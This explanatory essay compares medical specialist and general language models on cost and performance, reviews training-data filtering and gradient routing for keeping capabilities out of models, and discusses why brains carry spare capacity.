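*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on up to 30 medical benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to dosage calculations and conversations with patients. It ranked the models by win rate, a weighted average of how often each one beat the others. On tests whose answers a program could check, medical fine-tuning raised the win rate of the general model Gemma 3 from 0.321 to 0.378 in its 4-billion-parameter version and from 0.461 to 0.502 in its 27-billion-parameter version. The gain for AntAngelMed, another medical model, is unclear because the paper reports it as 0.035 in one place and 0.002 in another.

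The best models overall were nevertheless generalists. On the checkable tests, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest win rate, at 0.663. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 0.598, slightly below the 0.603 of Qwen3-235B, the general model it was built from. On open-ended tasks, Baichuan-M3 beat Qwen3-235B by 0.568 to 0.516, but GPT-5.2 beat both with 0.639.

GPT-5.1 cost the least per question of the five rented models, and it outperformed every medical model on both kinds of test. GLM-4.7, the best downloadable model, cost more per question than the cheapest rented models, even though Warner and colleagues assumed that each processor cost only $2 an hour. It generated over five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 before answering. Baichuan-M3 cost less to run than Qwen3 because it generated far fewer tokens, so specialisation can save money by shortening a model's reasoning, even if the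 model is no smaller. The researchers did not have time to find the most efficient settings for every model they ran themselves, so some of those costs are probably too high.

#### Facts supplied or remembered

Fine-tuning may be less useful if the model can look things up. For *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many medical studies. Other language models scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the published one.

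| What the model received | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B, the medical version |
|---|---|---|
| Only the title | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| The title and summaries of the original studies | 2.58 | 2.72 |

With only the title, the medical version outperformed the general model by 0.40 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With the summaries, its lead was only 0.14 points and could have been due to chance. The summaries improved the general model by 0.81 points, about twice the gain from fine-tuning without them.

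Ha and colleagues also had people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health score 20 of the meta-analyses. In their scores, the medical version led by 0.43 without the summaries and 0.15 with them. These leads are almost the same as those in the automatic scores, but neither was statistically significant in so small a sample, so the human scores can't confirm the effect on their own.

Looking things up also costs money. A company pays for fine-tuning once, but it pays to process the summaries with every request, and the typical meta-analysis came with 11. Every model in this study also accepted summaries that the researchers had altered to state the opposite of the truth, so the company has to pay for reliable sources too.

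#### A small model for German hospitals

Hospitals may have a reason besides price to use small models. Data protection rules can make it impractical to send patients' records to an outside provider, so a hospital may need a model that runs on its own computers. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a specialised German medical model with 7 billion parameters could compete with a general model with 24 billion.

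Researchers extracted 7.3 million medical documents from a collection of German web pages, which took about 400 hours of processor time before training. They continued training a general model, Qwen2.5-7B, on these documents, then blended its weights with the original ones to recover its ability to follow instructions. Its average on four German medical tests rose from 59.1% to 65.3%. A larger general model scored 71.9%, so specialisation closed about half the gap.

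When another language model judged pairs of answers, the small model's win rate against the large one rose from 0.09 to 0.31. Doll and colleagues emphasise this roughly 3.5-fold increase, but the specialist still lost most of the comparisons. They gave the large model the same medical training, which raised its test scores to 74.9% but made it lose to its original version in the paired comparisons. Another 7-billion-parameter model began to mix languages in almost every answer after the training, and test scores alone would not have revealed either problem.

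#### A specialist that did worse

Specialisation can also fail to improve a model's performance in its own field. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a medical version on terms from patients' records. The general model chose the right definition 76.1% of the time and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When asked whether a term was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand, the general model was right 58.8% of the time and the medical one 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

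Nearly all of the second gap came from ordinary words that the medical model labelled as jargon. The model was also overconfident, which could make its mistakes harder to catch. Keng and Sun found that information about jargon was held in largely the same parts of both models, but the medical model gave more weight to the parts that favoured labelling a term as jargon. These results come from one pair of models, so they show that medical training can make a model worse at this task, but not how often it does.

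#### Which comparison matters

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing specialised models with different baselines. Medical training usually improved a small model over the version it started from, especially when the model had to rely on memory. It improved large models much less consistently, and small specialised models seldom matched the best general ones.

A company that can rent any model needs to know whether a specialist is good enough to replace the best generalist it could rent for the same money. The specialist's improvement over its starting version doesn't answer that. In medicine, these studies mostly favour the generalist, and mistakes can easily cancel out a saving of $1.80 per thousand requests. A hospital that has to keep records on its own computers has fewer options, so even an imperfect specialist may be worth $50,000 to it.

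### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

BloombergGPT was an early example of how quickly a specialised model can lose its advantage. Bloomberg, a financial data company, announced the 50-billion-parameter model in March 2023 after training it from scratch. About half of the training text was financial, much of it from Bloomberg's own archives, and the model did better on financial tasks than general models of similar size.

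OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Later that year, Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on financial tasks and compared its results with those published for BloombergGPT. GPT-4 did better on most of the tasks, including judging the tone of news and answering questions about company reports, but BloombergGPT was better at picking out the names of people, places and companies.

GPT-4 almost certainly took far more computation to train than Bloomberg's model, so the comparison doesn't show that Bloomberg would have got a better model by spending the same money on general text. But OpenAI could recover the cost of GPT-4 from customers in every industry, while Bloomberg could recover the cost of its model only from financial work.

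## What it costs to leave a capability out from the start

Bloomberg narrowed its model by adding financial text, but developers can also narrow a model by leaving text out. In data filtering, they remove material on a subject from the training data so that the model never learns that subject. They usually do this for safety. A model that helps biologists might also help someone who wants to start an epidemic, and a developer who has published a model's weights can't take them back. Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge after training, but this has proved less durable than leaving it out.

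A filtered model with 7 billion parameters needs as much memory and computation per answer as an unfiltered one of the same size, and developers choose that size whether or not they filter the text. Training takes just as long if other text replaces what the filter removed, and running the filter takes some computation. Filtering can therefore make up for this extra computation only if the model does better at everything else because it never had to store the missing subject.

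### Removing medicine but keeping biology

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of a series of models without weakening their knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous abilities, because models as small as theirs are too weak for tests of those abilities to show a difference. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and viruses as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health, or genetics with no medical use. They trained the models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages and gave the larger ones more text.

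The simplest filter removes whole documents, but medical text is often mixed with other text. Only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens. The document filter flagged 18% of all documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. It therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and still let through medical passages in other documents. Models can learn from such passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

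Rathi and Radford therefore also filtered individual tokens, in two ways. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the context, but training ignores the model's predictions of them. Removal also ignores these predictions and replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it, but this leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

### Labelling the tokens

To label individual tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can describe in words. They worked in four steps:

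1. Take an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and have another language model describe each feature.
2. Keep the features that are clearly medical, which left 600.
3. Label a token as medical if it activates at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above average).
4. Extend the label to any neighbouring token that activates at least one of the features, and repeat until no more tokens qualify.

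The last step catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", where only the final word is obviously medical.

Running a model with 9 billion parameters over all the training text would take too much computation, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens. It combines two small language models, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards, because the words on both sides help to show whether a "virus" infects people or computers. On web pages it had an F1 score of 0.894. This score combines recall, the share of medical tokens that the classifier catches, with precision, the share of its medical labels that are right:

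F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier with 89% precision and 90% recall would score about the same.

Rathi and Radford say that running the classifier takes a small fraction of the computation used in pretraining. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes two. If the two halves of the classifier have 224 million parameters each, labelling the text takes about 8% as much computation as training the 1.8-billion-parameter model on it. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the figure would be 0.15%. Training the classifier takes additional computation, but this doesn't have to grow with the size of the model either.

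### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

A rise in loss is hard to interpret, because the same improvement takes far more computation late in training than early on. Rathi and Radford therefore converted losses into computation:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered one. The slowdown grew with model size.

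If the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, computation grows with the square of that number. On that assumption, the document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model does about as well as one with 22 million. But the smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, and training it took about 1/890 of the computation used for the largest. The figure of 7,000 therefore seems to come from extending a trend line beyond the models Rathi and Radford trained. The effect is clearly very large, but its exact size is uncertain.

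The researchers also tested medical knowledge directly, because predicting medical text is not the same as knowing medicine. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their written answers were often fluent but wrong. One answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. All three filtered models gave answers that distinguished a cold from Covid partly by how cold it was.

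A developer who filters medical content out of a model's training data would still need to train the model to decline medical questions. This was easier with the token-filtered model, which, after the same training, refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. But the token-filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to allow questions about one and not the other.

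Token filtering slightly lowered the largest model's scores in biology and had no effect on its scores in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects. In models with 521 million parameters, the researchers varied how much text the filters removed, from 3% to 50% of tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. The filters that removed the most text made the models worse at everything.

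### Document filtering in a larger model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training documents of models with 6.9 billion parameters to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured this knowledge with questions on safer neighbouring topics. A classifier checked documents flagged by a list of suspicious words, which took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of those in the main stage of training.

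All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, with some of the remaining text repeated to replace what the filter removed. Filtering therefore did not reduce the models' size or the amount of training. On questions where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology, although they warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

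Filtering may work better for facts than for tendencies. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes left models less robust after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be rude without any precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small part of the training text.

### Giving the knowledge its own place

Filters miss some of the text they target and flag some text they shouldn't. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter could catch 98% of the targeted text, but only 44% of what it flagged was on target. Gradient routing is an alternative that tolerates more errors. The developer leaves the unwanted text in the training data, but confines what the model learns from it to a reserved set of parameters and deletes those parameters after training.

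In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They trained it so that the digits 0 to 4 shaped only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. A second network that received only the last 16 could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every lower digit. Leaving the lower digits out of training would not have achieved this, because when the researchers trained a network on only half of the digits, its 32 numbers still held enough information to reconstruct the other half. Removing every example of a skill from the training data can therefore fail to remove the skill if the remaining data also teach it.

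In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's internal list of numbers. Oregon, Texas and Sacramento became associated with the same position, although nobody had routed them there. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Because of it, what a model learns from unwanted text that the labels miss may still end up mostly in the part of the model reserved for such text.

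Shilov and colleagues developed a version that treats text in three ways:

- Text labelled as biology passes through the whole network but changes only the reserved parameters.
- A sample of text on other subjects passes through with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- The remaining text trains the whole network as usual.

To test how well this copes with missed labels, they removed Spanish from a small bilingual model. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about a million Spanish tokens. With document filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

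### Does leaving something out help the rest?

Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. Deleting these parts shrinks the model by only about 2%.

They compared gradient routing with two filters. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, while the broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives the penalty, or loss of ability, as a percentage of training computation. A penalty of 7% means the unfiltered model could have matched the restricted model with 7% less computation, and a negative penalty means the restricted model did better.

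| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient routing, after deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on culture, geography and history. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones spent more steps on the remaining subjects. Shilov and colleagues attribute the improvement to this extra training, which would mean that filtering freed training time rather than parameters.

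The extra text may not explain the whole gain. Removing biology with the narrow filter left room for about 3.8% more text on everything else, which should be equivalent to roughly 4% more computation, not 10%. Parameters no longer needed for biology could account for the difference, but so could an error in the conversion to computation, which relies on a curve fitted to only four models.

Loss masking gives a fairer test, because the filtered and unfiltered models receive the same text and differ only in whether they are trained to predict the medical tokens. If medicine had been taking capacity from other subjects, masking those tokens should have improved performance on the other subjects. Rathi and Radford found no effect on subjects outside biology and a slight decline in biology.

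But a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. Suppose the missing subject would have used 8% of a model's capacity, and the part of the loss that depends on model size is proportional to 1/N^0.3, where N is the number of parameters. Freeing that capacity would reduce this part of the loss by only 2.5%, which would be hard to detect with multiple-choice questions.

Removing much more text can make a large difference, as removing the junk did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. But safety filters usually remove far less, and the text they remove is more similar to what remains than the junk was.

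Related subjects got worse. The narrow filter left every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment in place, and the model trained on slightly more of them, yet it still had a 7% penalty there. Some of what a model knows about medicine evidently comes from reading about biology, as the argument for broad training would predict. (The 67% penalty is weaker evidence of this, because the broad filter removed the articles on those subjects too.)

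### When restriction is worth its price

Filtering is a poor way to save money, because leaving medical text out of a large coding model's training data doesn't reduce the computation needed to run it. The case for filtering is strongest when a capability could do serious harm, few people have a legitimate use for it, and it depends on specific facts that a classifier can find. Publishing the weights strengthens the case, since the developer can't control what people do with the model afterwards.

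The classifier may be the smallest part of the price:

cost of restriction = filtering + harm to related subjects + (chance of needing the knowledge later × cost of restoring it)

Suppose a training run costs $10 million. A classifier that uses 0.83% as much computation adds $83,000. A 10% chance of having to repeat the run with the missing text adds an expected $1 million.

Restoring the knowledge may not require a new training run. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still answer questions about the missing subject when the prompt contained the relevant facts. They suggest that a company could give trusted users access to a database of those facts. Such access would make a filtered model more useful to a vaccine researcher, for example. But the finding also means that filtering alone offers little protection when the information is easy to look up.

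Another option is to train the model further on the missing text. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer, because most of the effect of filtering comes early in training. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. But that experiment only varied when filtering began and did not test stopping it, so it is only indirect evidence about restoring knowledge. Shilov and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model may learn less from text added after pretraining than it would have from the same text during pretraining.

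Gradient routing could avoid the choice by producing two models from one training run, a full version for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. So far, though, the settings that removed biology most thoroughly have left the full version with an 85% penalty in biology even before deletion. Looser settings reduced this to 30%, with almost no harm to other subjects, but the penalty after deletion was then only 88%, compared with 95% for the narrow filter. A developer who needs one model that is strong in biology and another that reliably lacks biology knowledge may still do better to train them separately.

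## Why brains are built with more capacity than they use

Natural selection favours traits that helped earlier generations survive and have children, so it is hard to see how it could produce a brain that can do far more than its owner needs. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, raised this problem in 1869 and developed it in an 1870 essay. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, and a few of them also apply to language models.

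### Wallace's puzzle

Wallace, in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*, argued from four premises:

1. Natural selection improves an organ only as far as its owner's present needs require, and cannot prepare it for future needs.
2. Brain size is one of the most important measures of mental power.
3. The people he called "savages" had brains nearly as large as those of Europeans, and so did prehistoric people.
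4. Their way of life required few mental abilities that animals lacked.

Wallace based his third premise on measurements of the space inside skulls. The averages were 94 cubic inches for Germanic peoples, 91 for Inuit and 82 for Aboriginal Australians and Tasmanians, compared with 28 for orangutans and 30 for gorillas. Yet he thought a trained mathematician had more than a thousand times the mathematical ability of someone who could count only to five. He argued that a forager needed a brain only slightly larger than a gorilla's but had one "very little inferior to that of a philosopher". He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as farmers guide the breeding of cattle.

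Some critics disputed the first two premises. *Man and Natural Selection* (1871) replied that people can tame animals and teach them things they never do in the wild, which suggests that many species have more brain power than they normally use. Another reviewer objected that elephants and whales have larger brains than Napoleon had, according to *Review of Contributions to the Theory of Natural Selection*, an entry in SciPer's index of science in nineteenth-century magazines. This second objection is weaker, because large animals generally have large brains and Wallace could have measured brain size relative to body size. The objection about tame animals removes the need for an explanation peculiar to humans, but it doesn't explain why the surplus exists.

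### What foragers do with their brains

Wallace's fourth premise was badly wrong. *The cognitive niche* (Pinker, 2010) quotes an anthropologist's description of Yanomamö hunters in South America catching an armadillo. They recognise an occupied burrow by a kind of insect that gathers nowhere else. They fill the burrow with smoke from burning termite nests, see where the smoke comes out, and seal those exits. On one hunt they dug several holes without finding the animal. One man then tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the tunnel and twirled it so that the others could hear where the knot was. He laid the vine along the ground to show the tunnel's course, and the next hole they dug was in the right place.

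Pinker calls this way of living the "cognitive niche", a term from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Other species evolve their defences over many generations, whereas people can invent a trap within a lifetime and teach others to make it. Language makes knowledge more valuable by letting people share it, and cooperation gives them a reason to do so. Pinker also cites data showing that men in foraging societies produce less food than they eat until they are 18, reach their peak at 32 and stay near it until 45. Strength probably peaks earlier, so knowledge seems to make up much of a hunter's skill.

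This explains why foragers need large brains, but not why those brains can do algebra. Pinker answers partly that people don't find such things easy. He says that most societies have had exact words only for "one" and "two", with "many" for anything more, and that students of physics have to unlearn their intuitions. The rest of his answer is a process he calls metaphorical abstraction. English speakers say that a messenger "went" from Paris to Istanbul, and also that a light "went" from green to red. The same inferences work for physical movement and for more abstract changes. If a parcel moves from X to Y, it is now at Y and no longer at X, just as Lisa owns the parcel and Michael no longer does once he gives it to her. A mind that evolved to keep track of objects could therefore reason about ownership, or about the value of a variable.

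Some of the evidence comes from children's mistakes, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", which a child is unlikely to have copied from an adult. Such mistakes are good evidence that children connect time with space, but much weaker evidence that mathematicians use the same mental mechanisms as hunters.

If Pinker is right, the skills Wallace found unused didn't require unused brain tissue. A person could use the same neurons to track an armadillo or, in a different life, to prove theorems, much as hands that evolved for gripping can play the piano. (Wallace thought the hand was also more capable than its owner needed.) The number of things a brain could learn to do therefore doesn't show how much of it is idle.

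### By-products of a large brain

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had a broader explanation. He and the biologist Richard Lewontin borrowed the word "spandrel" from architecture, where it refers to the tapering spaces that inevitably form between arches supporting a dome. In St Mark's in Venice, artists covered these spaces with mosaics, but the builders did not create the spaces for that purpose. Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, defines spandrels as necessary by-products of another design decision. A related term is exaptation, which *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* explains as the co-opting of a trait from an old function for a new one.

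In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould argues that the brain's computing power lets it do thousands of things unrelated to the reasons it became large. *Adaptations Exaptations Spandrels* (1998), an assessment of this idea by evolutionary psychologists, lists art, language, commerce and war among his examples. A letter in The New York Review of Books raises the main objection, that natural selection is the only known cause of complex design. This objection is serious for language, which has an intricate structure and which nearly every child learns without lessons, but it has little force for philosophy, which most people never study.

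Gould and Pinker disagree less about philosophy than they seem to. Pinker thinks exaptation doesn't need a primary role in explaining how mental mechanisms evolved. But in his own account of science, people use mechanisms that evolved for handling objects and dealing with one another to think about other things. He and Gould disagree over how many human abilities arose this way.

Brain size may be a by-product of selection on another trait. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes a mathematical model in which females divide their energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain learns skills that bring in food. Fertility depends only on the number of ovarian follicles that are nearly ready to release an egg, so selection acts directly on follicles and not on the brain. The model still reproduces many features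 of how brain and body size developed and evolved in six human and related species.

"By-product" has a technical meaning here, since the brain in the model is still useful because it provides energy. The model also assumes that the chance of survival is the same at every age, so in the model a large brain cannot help anyone escape a predator, and a baby's large head cannot endanger its mother. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call these assumptions strong and say that later versions can relax them.

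### Losing half the synapses

Young children also have many more synapses than adults, a surplus that researchers can count. In 1979 the neurologist Peter Huttenlocher reported about 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre in the frontal cortex of adults and about 50% more at the age of one or two, which means the density later falls by about a third. Navlakha, Barth and Bar-Joseph (2015), in *Decreasing-Rate Pruning Optimizes the Construction of Efficient and Robust Distributed Networks*, cite later work that puts the fall at 50–60%. These figures are densities, and a child's brain is still growing at two, so the total number of synapses falls by less. If density fell by 55% while the tissue grew by a fifth, for example, the total would fall by 46%.

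Navlakha and colleagues measured the decline more closely in 41 mice aged 14 to 40 days. They studied a small part of the cortex that receives signals from one whisker. Software found 21,355 synapses in 9,754 microscope images.

| Age in days | Synapses per image |
|---|---|
| 14 | 1.86 |
| 19 | 3.30 |
| 23 | 2.50 |
| 28 | 1.95 |
| 40 | 1.64 |

A curve fitted to all the data shows a 40% loss of synapses in the ten days after the peak and an 11% loss in the next ten. The researchers set the software to detect about half of the real synapses at every age, so the relative changes are more reliable than the absolute counts.

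The usual explanation is that the brain makes too many connections and experience selects the useful ones. But synapse counts measure only the net change. If a region goes from 100 synapses to 50, it may have lost 50 and made none, or lost 80 and made 30.

In their 1997 paper *The neural basis of cognitive development*, Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski argued that activity also guides where nerve fibres branch and form new connections, so the brain adds structure as it learns rather than simply producing a random surplus and selecting from it. If much of the wiring develops this way, a child's brain doesn't need to contain every connection it might later use.

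### Pruned networks and grown networks

Navlakha and colleagues also ran simulations to see whether overbuilding could be better than growth. Their networks had to carry messages between pairs of nodes. In the basic version, half of the nodes sent messages and the other half received them, but the program didn't know which were which. The pruning method has four steps:

1. Connect the nodes very densely.
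2. Send messages by the shortest routes available.
3. Count how often each connection carries a message.
4. Remove some of the least-used connections and repeat until only the permitted number is left.

The growing method started with just enough connections to link all the nodes, then added shortcuts along busy routes. A third method chose connections at random. All three produced networks with the same number of connections, and the researchers tested them on new messages.

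With an average of two connections per node, the pruned networks were 4.5 times as efficient as the grown ones, measured by the average length of a message's route. They were also over 20 times as robust, measured by the number of alternative routes nearly as short as the best one. But the pruned networks were only 1.8 times as efficient as the random ones. The random networks were therefore about 2.5 times as efficient as the grown ones, so outperforming the grown networks is weak evidence for pruning. The grown networks did poorly largely because they depended heavily on the sparse set of connections they started with, so the simulation is not a fair test of the growth that Quartz and Sejnowski described.

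In the sparsest networks, removing most of the surplus connections early, as the mice did, gave networks 20% more efficient than pruning at a constant rate and 30% more efficient than leaving most of it until late. Many useless connections can be identified after a few messages, and removing them early leaves time to adjust the rest. Networks pruned late overfitted by keeping too many direct links between pairs of nodes that had exchanged messages in training but were unlikely to do so again.

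Navlakha and colleagues note that a central planner would do better to collect all the data first and prune once at the end. A brain has no central planner, since each synapse can respond only to local signals. The simulations leave out many features of real neural networks, including connections of different strengths and signals that inhibit other neurons. The results show that overbuilding can help a network that must organise itself, but not how much a brain gains from it.

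### How much wiring DNA can specify

Overproduction may also save genetic information. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four possibilities and so carries at most 2 bits. The whole genome therefore holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of where each of 10^14 synapses should go would take

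10^14 × 36 = 3.6 × 10^15 bits

A full list of the brain's connections would be nearly 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Even if each neuron could connect only to 10,000 others nearby, the list would take about 13 bits per synapse and would still be over 200,000 times too long.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that the genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain, so it has to contain wiring rules instead. A very small nervous system can be listed in full. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and a list of its connections would take roughly 60,000 bits, a tiny fraction of its genome. A rule such as "connect to your nearest thousand neighbours" takes the same number of bits for a million neurons as for a billion, but chance or experience then has to supply the remaining detail.

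In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the blog LessWrong, Jacob Cannell describes the cortex as a simple pattern repeated many times, so the main visual area, with about 200 million neurons, need not take more DNA to specify than a much smaller region. If so, a larger brain requires few extra genetic instructions, whereas precise wiring requires many, and it could be easier for a species to evolve a large, loosely specified brain than a small one with exactly the right connections.

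Short rules can also produce complicated innate behaviour, so the arithmetic doesn't show that brains learn most of what they do. Zador argues that such rules give animals most of their abilities at birth. Some prey animals can walk within hours of being born, long before they could have learned by trial and error. He adds that the small size of the genome may even help, by ruling out wiring that suits only a few unusual situations.

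### General learning or a "crowded zoo"

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argue that natural selection produced many specialised mechanisms. In a passage Cannell quotes, they call the mind a "crowded zoo" of programs for particular problems, such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators. Two of their arguments are that a completely general learner would have too many possibilities to consider, and that some lessons take too long to learn. For example, nobody could discover from personal experience, in time to act on it, that the children of a brother and sister tend to be less healthy.

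Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a reasoning puzzle. People see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Fewer than a quarter choose correctly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but roughly 65–80% do when it is about people taking a benefit they aren't entitled to. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats. But a lifetime of practice in noticing unfairness could explain the same result.

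Cannell defends nearly the opposite view, that evolution supplies a learning system, a rough layout and some simple circuits, and experience supplies almost everything else. He cites experiments in which surgeons redirected the nerves from young ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed cells that respond to edges, as the visual cortex does, and the ferrets could use it to see, though less well than normal. He also cites blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in "visual" cortex.

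These cases are strong evidence that much of the cortex can take on different jobs. It may still have built-in preferences, because a similar layout could suit the patterns in both sights and sounds. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and cerebellum, starts without useful content and learns from scratch. In his account, the brainstem and hypothalamus, which make up most of the rest, contain innate circuits that control drives and reflexes and guide what the other parts learn.

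If Cosmides and Tooby are right, an idle part of the brain probably handles a specific problem that is not present at the moment, such as a predator, whereas on Cannell's view it may not have learned a job yet. Either explanation could account for the low activity described in "How much of the brain is in use", so we cannot distinguish between them by measuring activity alone.

The economist Robin Hanson suggests in a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the brain is an unusually large box of specialised tools that can work together in many ways, and that the surplus makes new combinations easier to find. His example is a puzzle in which logic gates must turn four inputs into four outputs. Four gates are enough for any single solution, but a random search works well only with many more, such as 16. Similarly, many single-celled organisms make more enzymes than they need at any one time,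 despite the energy it takes. Skeletons have no spare bones, and Hanson thinks this is because the demands on them are more predictable.

His argument has to be consistent with Wallace's first premise, which still holds. Natural selection can't keep an organ for what it might become, so spare tools have to be useful in the meantime, perhaps because they help individuals learn or recover from injury.

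### What spare capacity costs animals

A child's brain uses an even larger share of the body's energy than an adult's. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that this share peaks at about 43% of daily energy use, around age five. Children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when their brains use the most energy, which suggests that the brain's demands delay the body's growth. Pinker lists other drawbacks of intelligence, including the need for a pelvis wide enough for a baby's head and the risk of injury during birth and from falls.

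Animals can lose capacity that stops being useful. The Mexican tetra is a small fish with a sighted form that lives in rivers and blind forms that live in caves. In 2015, Damian Moran and colleagues measured the oxygen used by the sighted form's eyes and visual brain tissue, and estimated that vision takes about 15% of a 1-gram fish's resting energy and 5% of an 8.5-gram fish's. In a dark cave with little food, a fish that didn't grow eyes would save that energy. Saving energy may not be the whole explanation, since some of the genetic changes that shrink the eyes also seem to add taste buds, which are useful in the dark.

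Experiments with fruit flies show that an ability to learn can put an animal at a disadvantage even when it isn't using that ability. Over many generations, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred flies from those that best remembered which food had tasted bitter. In 2003 they reported that the larvae of these flies competed less well than ordinary larvae when food was scarce, although the competition didn't require them to learn anything about bitter food. In a later experiment, flies that had formed long-term memories died sooner than others when they had no food or water. Both the ability and its use therefore seem to put flies at a disadvantage.

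Whether spare capacity is worth keeping depends on how often an animal needs it and how much it helps. Suppose a piece of brain tissue reduces the number of surviving offspring by 1%, because of the energy it uses. Each animal has a 1 in 50 chance of facing a drought, and animals without the tissue lose half of their offspring when that happens. On average they lose

1/50 × 50% = 1%

so the tissue exactly pays for itself. If droughts were slightly more common, natural selection would favour the tissue even though 49 animals in 50 never needed it. If they stopped altogether, it would tend to disappear, as the cavefish's eyes did. Capacity that looks unused in one lifetime may therefore be important over many.

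### Which reasons carry over to language models

| Reason for spare capacity | Brains | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | DNA holds at most 775 megabytes, and children don't inherit what their parents learned | The training program is short, but developers can copy learned weights of any size |
| Energy | Unused neurons need energy throughout life | Stored weights need almost none, though a running model's weights occupy memory |
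| Copying | Each brain serves one person and has no backup | Developers can train one model and adapt copies to different jobs |
| Choice of experience | Nobody knows beforehand what a child will need to learn | Developers choose the training data but can't predict every request |

The limit on how much information DNA can hold explains a lot about brains but little about a finished language model. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 14 gigabytes, about 18 times the maximum the human genome could hold, and a developer can copy all of it exactly. If children could inherit their parents' synapses this way, a family of accountants might not need brains that could learn other trades. The first model still has to learn from data, because nobody knows how to write its weights directly, but later models can start from that one.

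Energy use is a stronger argument against spare capacity in animals than in models. An animal has to keep supplying energy to the parts of its brain it rarely uses, whereas a company can store a large model on disk and load it only when needed.

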